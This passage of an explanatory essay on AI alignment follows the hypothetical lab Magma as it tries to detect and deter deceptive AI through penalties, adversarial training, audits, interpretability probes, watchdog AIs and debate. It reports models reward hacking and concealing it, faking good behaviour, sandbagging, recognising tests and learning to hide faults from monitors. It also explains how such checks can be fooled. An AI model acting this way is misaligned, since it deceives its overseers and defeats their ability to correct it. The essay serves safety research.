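| 50% | 1% | 0.02 | 99 |
| 5% | 1% | about 23 | 99 |
| 5% | 4% | 94 | 24 |

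If Magma catches half of all deception, it hardly needs a penalty, because losing the reward half the time is nearly enough to deter the AI. If it catches one deception in 20 and rarely accuses an honest AI, a heavy penalty can still deter deception. With the same detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 4%, no penalty makes honest work the AI's best option. Honesty has a higher expected reward than deception only if the penalty is above 94, but honest work then has an expected reward of about −2.8, and the AI would do better to refuse. Magma could penalise refusals too, but that would punish the AI for declining tasks that it ought to decline.

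A little algebra gives the general condition. A workable penalty exists only if

p/(1 − p) > 2f/(1 − f)

In words, the odds of catching a deception must be more than twice the odds of a false alarm. The factor of two comes from the assumption that successful deception earns twice as much reward as honest work. At a detection rate of 5%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 2.6%.

Karnofsky is therefore right that Magma could deter deception while missing most of it. If it caught 5% of deceptions and raised false alarms only 0.1% of the time, a penalty of 19 would be enough. But Siegmann and Lifland are right that a small chance of catching deception does not deter it alone. Magma also needs a very low rate of false alarms, which is hardest to achieve with subtle deception because it looks a lot like honest work.

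Magma would also have to know its own detection rate. Siegmann and Lifland imagine supervisors who believe they catch half of some kind of deception and double the penalty to compensate, when they actually catch 5%. In the example above, supervisors who believed this might set a penalty of 2 and think it more than enough. Deception would then earn 1.8 on average and honest work 0.97. An AI that knew the true rate would deceive them. The supervisors would have trouble discovering their mistake, because they do not see the deceptions they miss. They could plant deceptions of their own and count how many they catch, but a capable AI might think of ones that are harder to catch.

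Penalties can also lower the detection rate, because they may teach the AI to avoid only the deception its developers would notice, as Karnofsky warns on Cold Takes. Magma might start by catching half of all deceptions and end up with an AI that attempts only the kinds Magma catches 5% of the time.

Siegmann and Lifland add that the AI may have to care about reward for its own sake. Training uses reward to adjust an AI, but this does not guarantee that the AI will want reward, just as evolution shaped people through reproduction without making them want as many children as possible. An AI with some other aim might see a penalty only as a sign that its trainers are about to change it. It would still have a reason to avoid detection during training, but it might not care about the size of the penalty or the threat of one after training had ended.

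### Cheating by recent models

Reward hacking is when an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. By 2026 it was common enough to interfere with attempts to measure what AI could do. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to conceal what it had done.

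METR wanted to find GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

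The testers also left out the attempts that involved cheating. This gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and R&D World reported a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

A company that trained a model on tasks like these would face the same choice about every attempt. If its checks missed the cheating, it would reward the model as though it were at least 20 times as capable as it was under METR's usual rule, and so train it to cheat. METR had advantages that Magma's staff might lack, because the tasks were about software and OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, but it could still count only the cheating it detected. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post before publication, although the findings were unflattering to the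 company.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on the test makes it hard to argue that commercial pressure had solved the problem, because OpenAI had strong business reasons to want a model that does the work properly. The test does not show how the model learned to cheat, and a model that cheats on a programming test need not have hidden long-term aims.

A model that learns to cheat may also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported an experiment in which they taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to fake good behaviour, cooperate with malicious users and attempt to sabotage code, which nobody had trained it to do.

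If this happens in ordinary training, each missed case of cheating does more harm than the worked example allows for. The supervisor would be teaching the model to cheat on that kind of task, and might also be teaching it something about what kind of AI it is. But the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect is possible than that it is common.

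### What the fixes achieved

The Anthropic researchers first tried ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good behaviour in conversations. The model then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools, so a developer who judged it by chatting to it could miss the misbehaviour.

Other measures worked better. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did safety training that covered more varied situations. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but no longer picked up the wider misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat is not learning to disobey. Giving this permission could help Magma limit the damage from mistakes in its rewards, although the model would still cheat.

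In the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, short-sighted training also prevented several kinds of multi-step cheating. These results are useful, but in each case the researchers knew what cheating to look for. More generally, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that developers will probably succeed if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect, such as reward hacking, though they could still fail through carelessness. It compares this easy case to building a steam engine, and argues that the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme.

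The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that developers had not finished even the easy part by mid-2026. METR did notice and report the cheating, which is somewhat reassuring. But a sharp fall in detected cheating in a later model would be hard to interpret, because the model might only have learned to cheat in ways testers miss.

### How Google DeepMind plans to judge difficult work

Shah and colleagues describe how a real company hopes to deal with Magma's problem. Their goal, which they call amplified oversight, is to give feedback on any piece of an AI's work that is as good as the feedback of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. Nobody can give such feedback directly, so they plan to use AI systems to help people get closer to it.

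How much help people need to judge the AI's work depends on the task. If a computer can verify the result, as with some mathematical problems, it can supply the reward. If people can recognise good work more easily than they can produce it, they can compare the AI's attempts. If they can't easily recognise good work, an AI can point out possible mistakes for them to consider. For the hardest cases, the company puts most of its hope in debate, in which two AIs point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

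Long tasks also need more informative feedback. A rater who picks the better of two answers provides at most one bit of information, which is very little to learn from when the work would have taken a person weeks. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters could also correct the work, explain what is wrong with it, or give feedback on each step.

They also see a case for making an AI less inventive during training. An AI that tries fewer unusual strategies is less likely to stumble on a way to cheat, but also less likely to find a good solution that nobody expected.

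Careful human judgement will be too expensive for most of what an AI does, so Shah and colleagues would have cheaper AI judges do most of the marking. If a judge misses a kind of bad behaviour half the time, they think catching it the other half of the time will probably be enough to train it away. This agrees with the worked example, where a detection rate of 50% needed almost no penalty. There is less reason for confidence if the judge misses 19 cases out of 20, or if the AI can tell which cases the judge will miss.

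Google DeepMind also plans to monitor its AIs while they work. Shah and colleagues warn that a company may not want to use the monitor's findings as a training signal, because the AI might learn to hide bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up. Magma therefore has to decide whether to use each of its best detection methods in training. Doing so should make the rewards more accurate, but it may also make the method less reliable as a test of whether the training worked.

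Shah and colleagues call their approach a research agenda with many open problems, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished method. It covers many of the techniques Karnofsky had in mind for Magma, which suggests he was right to expect companies to be interested in them. Shah and colleagues still lack good evidence that these techniques work on tasks beyond human ability. Researchers usually imitate such tasks by hiding information from the judge or using a weaker AI as the judge, and neither is quite like a person supervising an AI that reasons better than that person does.

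## Training and testing for situations the AI has not met

Even perfectly accurate rewards only shape what an AI does in the situations it meets during training. Magma worries most about the first situation in which the AI could really seize power. Training can't include that situation, because if the AI did seize power, nobody could penalise it afterwards.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers train and test an AI on safe inputs, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to inputs where one failure could be irreversible. He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance, and engineers have got some very complex projects, such as the moon landing, right the first time it mattered.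 The AI also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, which are far fewer than the situations people can imagine.

But Magma knows much less about its AI than Carlsmith knows about his friend, and the AI's good behaviour could fail to carry over in several ways. The AI might have learned the wrong goal without any deceit. Suppose its goal is to keep experiments running. In training this never conflicts with obeying the staff, because they never order it to stop an experiment that is going well. When they do give that order, the AI is still as capable but pursues a goal they did not intend. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An AI that plays the training game could also behave well on purpose until it has a real opportunity to misbehave. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds the case of an AI that has no deceptive plan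 now but would form one if it had longer to think or learned more about its situation. Even thorough testing could miss this problem, because the AI would not have formed the plan yet.

Carlsmith also points out that fewer tests are safe to run as AI becomes more capable. An AI that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers, and one that is very good at manipulation may be dangerous to talk to. Magma can therefore experiment most freely with the systems it is least worried about.

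### Adversarial training

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where developers have to avoid the worst case. For high-stakes settings they proposed adversarial training, which they tried on a model that continued stories. The method is a loop:

1. An adversary, which may be a person or another AI, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave.
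2. A judge confirms that the behaviour really is bad.
3. The developers train the model on those inputs and penalise the misbehaviour.
4. The adversary searches again for ways to make the changed model fail.

Suppose Magma's research AI normally reports its failed experiments, but the adversary discovers that the AI hides them when a deadline is close. Magma trains the AI on many examples with deadlines until it stops hiding them. The adversary then finds that the AI also hides failures when a project's funding is at stake, so Magma trains it on those cases too. Eventually the adversary finds no more problems. Karnofsky thought in 2023 that such an intense effort could undo a good deal of the misalignment from earlier in training.

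When the adversary finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether the loop ever produces a robust model, because it may fix only the kind of failure that is easiest to find. They cite a study of language models that classify text. Adversarial training protected the larger models better, but attackers could still easily find inputs that fooled them.

A simple calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* shows how little a clean record proves, even when the tests are exactly like real use. Assume that the model has the same unknown chance of misbehaving on every occasion, and that before testing we consider every value of that chance equally likely. If the model passes n tests, the probability that it misbehaves at least once in the next m uses is

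m/(n + m + 1)

If Magma starts by treating every rate of misbehaviour as equally likely, then after a million clean tests it should expect about a 1% chance of misbehaviour in the next 10,000 uses, but a 50% chance in the next million. Cotra imagined hundreds of thousands of copies at work, so a million uses might not take long. These estimates are too pessimistic if Magma has other good reasons to trust the model. But they are far too optimistic if the model looks for differences between tests and real use, because the calculation assumes there are no such differences.

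### Relaxed adversarial training

Magma can't remove every difference between testing and real use. In Christiano's example, a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of an extremely large number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the adversary can't include them in a test because nobody knows them yet.

Christiano proposed letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing one. In this "relaxed" version, the adversary might describe "an input that contains the factors of this number". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on such an input, and training penalises the model if the overseer expects it to behave badly.

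The adversary can't have complete freedom in what it describes. It might offer "inputs that would make the AI want to kill everyone", and no model could pass a test on that description, since it assumes the failure. Developers could forbid descriptions like this, but *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* prefers to weigh each description by how likely it is to come up. The risk attached to a description is then roughly

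P(the AI meets such an input) × P(it behaves badly if it does)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI will see the factors during its working life, and a 50% chance that it would misbehave if it did. The risk is then 0.5%, and Magma can train against it without having the factors. For the impossible description, the chance of misbehaving is 100%, but the chance that the AI will ever see what it describes is tiny if the model is safe, so a safe model receives almost no penalty.

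Most of the difficulty is now in the overseer's task of estimating the second probability without ever running the situation. In practice, the overseer would need to look inside the model. Shah and colleagues describe a more concrete version in which developers alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to create the pattern that corresponds to believing it has seen the factors. The developers then penalise the model if it misbehaves. Shah and colleagues warn against creating the belief that the developers want the bad action. Penalising the model for acting on that belief could teach it to ignore what it takes to be its instructions, which is the opposite of what Magma wants.

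The overseer may also be untrustworthy. In Karnofsky's scheme, the overseer is the model itself, working with people and given extra time and help, so a model with bad aims might approve of its own behaviour. Karnofsky suggests using an older version that Magma already trusts. When the older version finds a problem, Magma searches its saved models for the point where the problem appeared, then retrains from just before it.

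If Magma checks its model only occasionally, the model could become deceptive between checks and try to fool the next one. Penalising bad signs throughout training might keep it from becoming deceptive, according to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). But a model under constant pressure to pass a check may learn to pass it without having the property being tested. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. Relaxed adversarial training also needs much better tools for reading and editing a model's beliefs than developers have, so Magma could start ordinary adversarial training at once but would have to treat the relaxed kind as research.

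### Whether one repair helps with the next problem

Both methods assume that training an AI to behave well in one new situation makes it more likely to behave well in another. Siegmann and Lifland call this the robustness generalisation assumption. In the hidden-failures example, Magma hopes its AI has learned to report failures honestly. The AI may instead have learned to report them only when there is a deadline or funding is at stake, and it may still hide them in a situation the adversary never thought of.

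Magma can test the assumption by leaving whole kinds of situation out of training and then testing the AI on them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such a study, done with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and refuse any task it can't do without breaking the rules.

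The tests consisted of 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built them separately from the training tasks, using different methods. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold drop for each. Because the models had not trained on these environments, the drop is good evidence that a repair can carry over to new situations.

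Deception fell less in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where a model might, for example, claim to have improved a user's code when it had not. The rate there dropped from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently in these conversations, so the two results are not directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why the second drop was smaller. In the Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, safety training in conversations had likewise failed to carry over to longer tasks with tools. Fixes seem to carry over quite well between similar situations. The evidence is weakest for what Magma needs, which is for fixes to carry over from tests to a real opportunity to seize power.

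### Tests that the AI recognises

One possible reason for the smaller drop is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo investigated this by editing the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed the thought that the situation might be a test, and rarer when they inserted it. The models also became more aware of tests after the training against scheming, which may explain part of the thirtyfold drop, though the published results don't show how much.

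Awareness also rose during ordinary reinforcement learning meant only to make models more capable, so Magma couldn't avoid the problem by leaving out the anti-scheming training. OpenAI expects awareness to keep rising if training methods stay the same.

Models do not always say when they suspect they are being tested. In work described in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model spontaneously mentioned a possible test in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. But when the institute asked after the interaction whether it had been a test, the newer model identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5%. Spontaneous mentions alone would therefore have suggested that awareness had fallen, when the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled. The same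 paper cites research suggesting that what a model learns about evaluations in training can make it behave more safely in them, even when it never mentions being in one.

A model can also identify more tests by suspecting a test everywhere, so researchers include real conversations. Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models this way on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026). They asked each model how likely a transcript was to come from a test. Their score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test higher than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. *EvalDetectBench* found that such scores depend on how researchers word the question and which model wrote the transcripts, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even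 so, the 0.95 score is worrying for Magma because its research AIs would be agents.

Models that don't mention a test may still distinguish it internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simple classifier, using only a model's activations, could tell test prompts from ordinary prompts in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models use it to decide how to behave. The editing experiment did show this for thoughts that o3 and o4-mini had written down.

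Magma should make its tests more realistic, but it can do so only up to a point. To be convincing, a staged opportunity to seize power has to look as though it would work, and the better the AI understands its situation, the more details Magma has to fake.

### What audits are for

Karnofsky wanted Magma to run intense, randomised audits of its AIs. Magma might put an AI in a virtual environment, give it an apparent chance to seize control of that environment, and see whether it does. It might also test an AI by giving it extraordinary powers, so that staff can learn about its goals and shape them. These techniques overlap with adversarial training, but Magma uses adversarial training to find failures and train them away, while Siegmann and Lifland see an audit mainly as a source of evidence.

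The evidence could show Magma which of its methods work. If three of its models seize control of the virtual environment and a fourth, trained differently, does not, Magma learns something about training that it would miss if it just corrected the three. It might then change its methods or take more time. The evidence could also persuade others. A rival lab might take more care after seeing an AI try to take over a simulated company, and policymakers might support stricter rules. Siegmann and Lifland add that tests are more useful when Magma is freer to change its plans. If it were going to release the model next month whatever happened, the audit would be of little use.

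Siegmann and Lifland agree that testing a few situations very thoroughly is plausibly better than testing many lightly, but they are unsure about the randomness. Their best guess is that Karnofsky had in mind surprise tests over several days or more, with inputs designed to trick the AI into revealing its aims. They are not sure this is feasible or even makes conceptual sense. They also mention a simulation in which very simple organisms faced random tests meant to hold them back. The organisms evolved to "play dead" some of the time and got through the tests. Such a strategy could appear easily because many organisms were evolving together, and Magma might not train its AI that way. But Siegmann and Lifland expect an advanced AI to be better at countering randomness than a simulated organism.

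*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* allows a rough estimate of how much surprise tests would help. Suppose the AI can't distinguish tests from real opportunities at all. It can still gamble by misbehaving at random with some small probability each time, hoping to pass every test and then misbehave when it counts. If it chooses the probability that gives it the best chance of success, the results are:

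| Tests for each real opportunity | Chance it passes every test | Chance it then misbehaves for real | Chance the gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 39% | 10% | 3.9% |
| 99 | 37% | 1% | 0.4% |

This calculation is fairly encouraging about randomly timed tests. Real opportunities to seize power should be rare, so Magma could probably arrange many fake ones for each real one, and it would usually catch an AI that gambled. But the calculation assumes that the AI can't tell the fake opportunities from the real ones, and research on evaluation awareness suggests that it often can, in which case random timing doesn't help much.

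### How well auditors find planted faults

Researchers have tried to measure how well audits work by training a model to have a secret fault and asking investigators to find it. In one exercise in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in its rewards. In another, investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Human investigators are slow and expensive, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer.

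*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger set of tests with an AI as the investigator. The researchers gave each version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They combined two ways of planting each fault with two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten final guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

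Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the fault 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool, which used another AI to supply a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Results varied a great deal with how the researchers had trained the models. The investigator's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

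These figures could understate or overstate Magma's prospects. The investigator was a small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with little time, and a stronger one might do better. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely. Magma would also not know how many faults there were, or whether there were any.

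The way the researchers made the models secretive illustrates a risk of adversarial training. At first the models often confessed when asked directly. The researchers used an automated adversary to find prompts that produced confessions, then trained the models on answers that gave nothing away. The models confessed much less often afterward, but their faults remained. Because the researchers did this deliberately, the experiment provides little evidence about how often concealment arises by accident. But Magma will be doing something quite similar if its adversary mostly finds admissions of bad aims and Magma trains those away.

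### Reading the AI's internal states

Looking inside a model might reveal what it would do in situations that Magma can't stage. Christiano argues that this could work because training only makes a part of a model capable if the model uses that part during training. An AI that would skilfully take over under certain conditions must therefore, in some sense, be checking for those conditions all along. Researchers might detect this check by studying the model on ordinary training data, without producing the conditions. He warns that the argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

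The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise some property from a model's activations. Shah and colleagues report that the best probes for lying reached at least 95% accuracy in conversations where a model had an incentive to lie. These probes learn from examples that people have labelled as true or false. Nobody knows how well they work on questions too hard for people to label, which are the questions Magma would most like to use them on.

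In 2023, Karnofsky had hopes for a 2022 method that needed no labels. It searches for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, on the theory that the model's own belief should behave this way. Shah and colleagues report that many arbitrary features also pass this test, and that in practice the method found whichever feature was most prominent in the data. Karnofsky had said only that he could easily imagine a descendant of the method working and would not be surprised if there were several other promising approaches, so the finding weakens one example but not his whole case.

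In *AuditBench*, tools that examine or alter a model's internal states raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for models that researchers had trained harder against confessing. On a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a tool that breaks activations into features people can recognise raised the number of successes from one to eight out of 16, while two of the conversational tools raised it to 15.

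The investigator often had the evidence and failed to use it. On the model that faked solutions to programming problems, one tool pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Another tool steered the models' activations toward honesty. The models then claimed faults they did not have, the investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find evidence of a fault than to work out what the fault is. This seems right, and it suggests that Magma will need good investigators as well as better tools.

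Siegmann and Lifland describe a much more ambitious use of such tools. If the tools were good enough, Magma might find the part of the AI that represents human values and the part that searches for plans, and make the AI search for plans that serve those values. Tools that can't reliably identify a bias about regulation are far from being able to do this.

### Keeping one tool out of training

If Magma trained its AI against a tool that detected deceptive thoughts, the AI might learn to think deceptively in ways the tool can't detect, just as it might learn to hide bad behaviour from a monitor. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues more generally that an AI is more likely to exploit a checking tool if the tool also supplies the AI's training signal, and less likely if the AI is trained towards a goal that has little to do with the tool.

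Karnofsky knew about this danger but hoped that an AI of roughly human ability would find it too hard to disguise its own internal states. That may underestimate the problem, because training adjusts the model towards whatever passes the check, and this can produce disguised internal states without the model planning it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes this risk in similar terms.

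Siegmann and Lifland suggest that Magma train models against one tool, Tool A, and keep a second, Tool B, for testing only. The two should work as differently as possible, so that learning to fool Tool A does little to help a model fool Tool B. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are deceptive and that Magma trains them until Tool A flags none of them. Training might make 15 of the 20 honest and teach the other five to hide their deception. If Tool B detects 90% of deceptive models and does not share Tool A's blind spots, it should still find four or five of them. If it shares most of those blind spots, it may find none, and Magma will gain confidence that the test doesn't justify.

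Shah and colleagues adopt the same principle as a general rule at Google DeepMind. They would use different techniques to train a model and to check the result, and might not give the AI judges used in training access to the interpretability tools they plan to use for checking. They think developers can generally reuse the checking tools to monitor the model in use. Developers might then choose among versions of a model partly by how often the monitor raises an alarm, which would favour versions that hide things from it, but Shah and colleagues expect this effect to be minor.

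Magma also has to decide what to do if Tool B detects a problem. Training the AI until Tool B no longer detects it would make Tool B a training tool like Tool A, and Magma would lose it as an independent test. Christiano advises treating such a discovery as a near miss and seriously reworking the project, unless Magma has a great deal of faith in its tools. A rework would take valuable time from Magma's lead, which is perhaps a year.

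For current models, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts, may be the most useful thing to keep out of training. OpenAI and Apollo could study evaluation awareness as they did only because they could read this reasoning, and they say their results depend on whether it can be trusted. If developers penalised suspicious reasoning, a model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while acting as before. OpenAI therefore joined other researchers in recommending that companies avoid training practices that make the reasoning less informative. It also said the field was not prepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

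Written reasoning can be incomplete even if Magma leaves it alone. The later Claude model mentioned tests less often while recognising more of them, and *EvalDetectBench* notes that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Magma should treat written reasoning as a tool that can reveal bad intentions but can't rule them out, and keep a probe or another internal tool in reserve. To find out whether the two tools share blind spots, Magma could plant a fault in models like those in *AuditBench*, train against one tool until it no longer detects the fault, and count how often the other still does. The results would be more reliable for planted faults than for natural ones, but they would at least show whether the second tool fails on planted faults, which are the easier test.

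## Using AIs to check other AIs

Magma's staff cannot read everything its AIs write, so they will need other AIs to do much of the checking. Karnofsky suggests training "watchdog" AIs to make the best case they can that another AI is dangerous, or that a particular measure would make it safer. A watchdog might point to suspicious behaviour or, ideally, to evidence from the other AI's internal states. People would investigate a random sample of its arguments in depth, then train it by rewarding criticisms that proved correct and important and penalising spurious ones.

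Suppose a watchdog AI makes 2,000 criticisms of a research AI and the staff have time to investigate 40 properly. If the watchdog can't predict which 40 they will choose, it does best by making criticisms that would survive an investigation. The staff only have to judge the flaws it points out.

Karnofsky sees many reasons why using AIs to check other AIs might fail, but he says we shouldn't be shocked if it worked extremely well. Good criticism would make the rewards in training more accurate. It could also make it harder for AIs already in use to work together against people.

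A watchdog may be useful even if it is no smarter than the AI it watches, because it has a different job. The research AI may look for any answer that people will rate highly, while the watchdog looks for evidence that a highly rated answer is misleading. If both are copies of the same model, the watchdog can probably think of the same tricks. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that deceiving such a watchdog might be like deceiving a copy of oneself, which may be harder to learn than deceiving a person.

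His simplest example is computer security. An AI with aims of its own might find a software weakness and not report it, because the weakness could be useful later in combination with others. An AI rewarded only for finding and fixing weaknesses would gain more by reporting it. Magma could also run several such AIs and reward each for finding weaknesses the others had missed. An AI that didn't report a weakness would then do badly in training, and another might well report it anyway.

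Karnofsky also says these checks could fail if people can't tell which AI is right, or if the AIs cooperate against their supervisors. Either problem might appear only once the AIs have become too capable to correct.

### How a debate could help a weaker judge

Researchers have mostly used debate to study the problem of judging, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which AI gave the most true, useful information. One AI can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

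The debaters follow a single line of argument until they reach something a person can judge, so they don't need to present every relevant consideration. In one of the paper's examples, they debate where somebody should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

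Another example, counting prime numbers, shows how little the judge might need to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. There are four primes from 1 to 8, so if she is truthful about those, she must claim three from 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and she has to divide her false claim again. After four divisions, she is claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime. The judge can easily check that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to a billion, the debate would need only about 30 divisions, and the judge would still check just one number.

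Irving and colleagues connect this to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations, meaning that the time they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. By checking one proposed answer, H can settle problems in the class NP. A debate with one answer and one rebuttal tests whether

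∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, there is an answer x to question q that the judge accepts whatever rebuttal y the opponent makes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can also grow as a power of the question's length, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes.

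Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect real AIs to solve every problem in PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two agents competed to choose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could not lie about the pixels they revealed. Debate needs some evidence that the agents can't falsify. The paper gives the example of a coin flip, which can't be usefully debated if the judge never sees how the coin landed.

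### Judges who make mistakes

The mathematical result assumes that the judge always gets the final, simple question right. Siegmann and Lifland think this is so unrealistic that the analogy is little evidence of whether debate would work with people. The primes example supports their view. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about the other 99 numbers. Alice can claim 26 primes and tell the truth about everything except 91. Bob can correctly object at every step, but the debate will end at 91 and he will lose.

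If the judge instead made a random mistake in 1% of checks, Alice would nearly always lose. The mistake about 91 is damaging because Alice knows about it and can choose where to lie. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to make the theory more realistic by allowing for two kinds of error in each round, since a check may pass a false claim or the person may carry out the check incorrectly. This is a better starting point, but somebody still has to estimate both error rates for each use, and a clever debater may know more about them than the staff do.

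The honest debater can also have trouble finding the flaw in an opponent's argument. Siegmann and Lifland cite earlier work on "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater's argument contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Bob could locate the error in the primes example because he knew the right total for each half. In a long scientific argument, he might know that the conclusion was false without knowing which step was wrong.

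Theorists have made some progress on the debaters' difficulties. The original framework could require an honest debater to do an exponentially large amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against a dishonest one that does exponentially more. The protocols also work for AIs whose behaviour is partly random. Later work by Brown-Cohen and others aims to reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. This work doesn't address the problem of judges who hold mistaken beliefs.

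### Courts and watchdogs

Siegmann and Lifland consider the reply that trial by jury works fairly well, although lawyers argue for opposite sides and jurors are not experts. They answer that juries may succeed because people are less deceptive and more cautious than an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal. They also doubt that a contest between two sides is the best way to find the truth. In the inquisitorial systems of many civil-law countries, the judge runs the investigation, questions witnesses and looks for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. They found only weak and inconclusive evidence on which system reaches the truth more often.

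Karnofsky's watchdogs combine features of both systems. A watchdog argues one side, like a prosecutor, but the staff investigate some of its charges themselves instead of deciding from the arguments alone. This should help with the problem of the mistaken judge, since staff who carefully investigated the claim about 91 would find the number's factors. It helps less if the staff would need years of study to understand the charge.

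*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes debate between AIs, an earlier idea similar to the watchdog. Each debater can inspect the other's internal states and win by presenting evidence of deceptive or dangerous thinking. It can also question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate, which should make it harder for the opponent to change its story. Siegmann and Lifland accept that debate may suit some narrow questions, such as whether an AI's internal state shows that it intends to kill people later, but they would not rely on it alone.

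Magma may not need the right verdict every time. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out what a company would have to show to rely on debate for an AI that does research inside the company and might sabotage it with false results. The company would have to show that:

- the AI has become good at debate;
- doing well at debate implies that it is mostly honest;
- it will not become much less honest in use, where training continues;
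- the company can tolerate some errors in the AI's work.

Siegmann and Lifland's objections mainly challenge the second claim. The fourth claim depends on the job. Magma could survive a few false results if its staff repeated important experiments, but a single false report that the next model was safe could be disastrous. Buhl presents the argument as a sketch and identifies open research problems.

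### What the experiments have found

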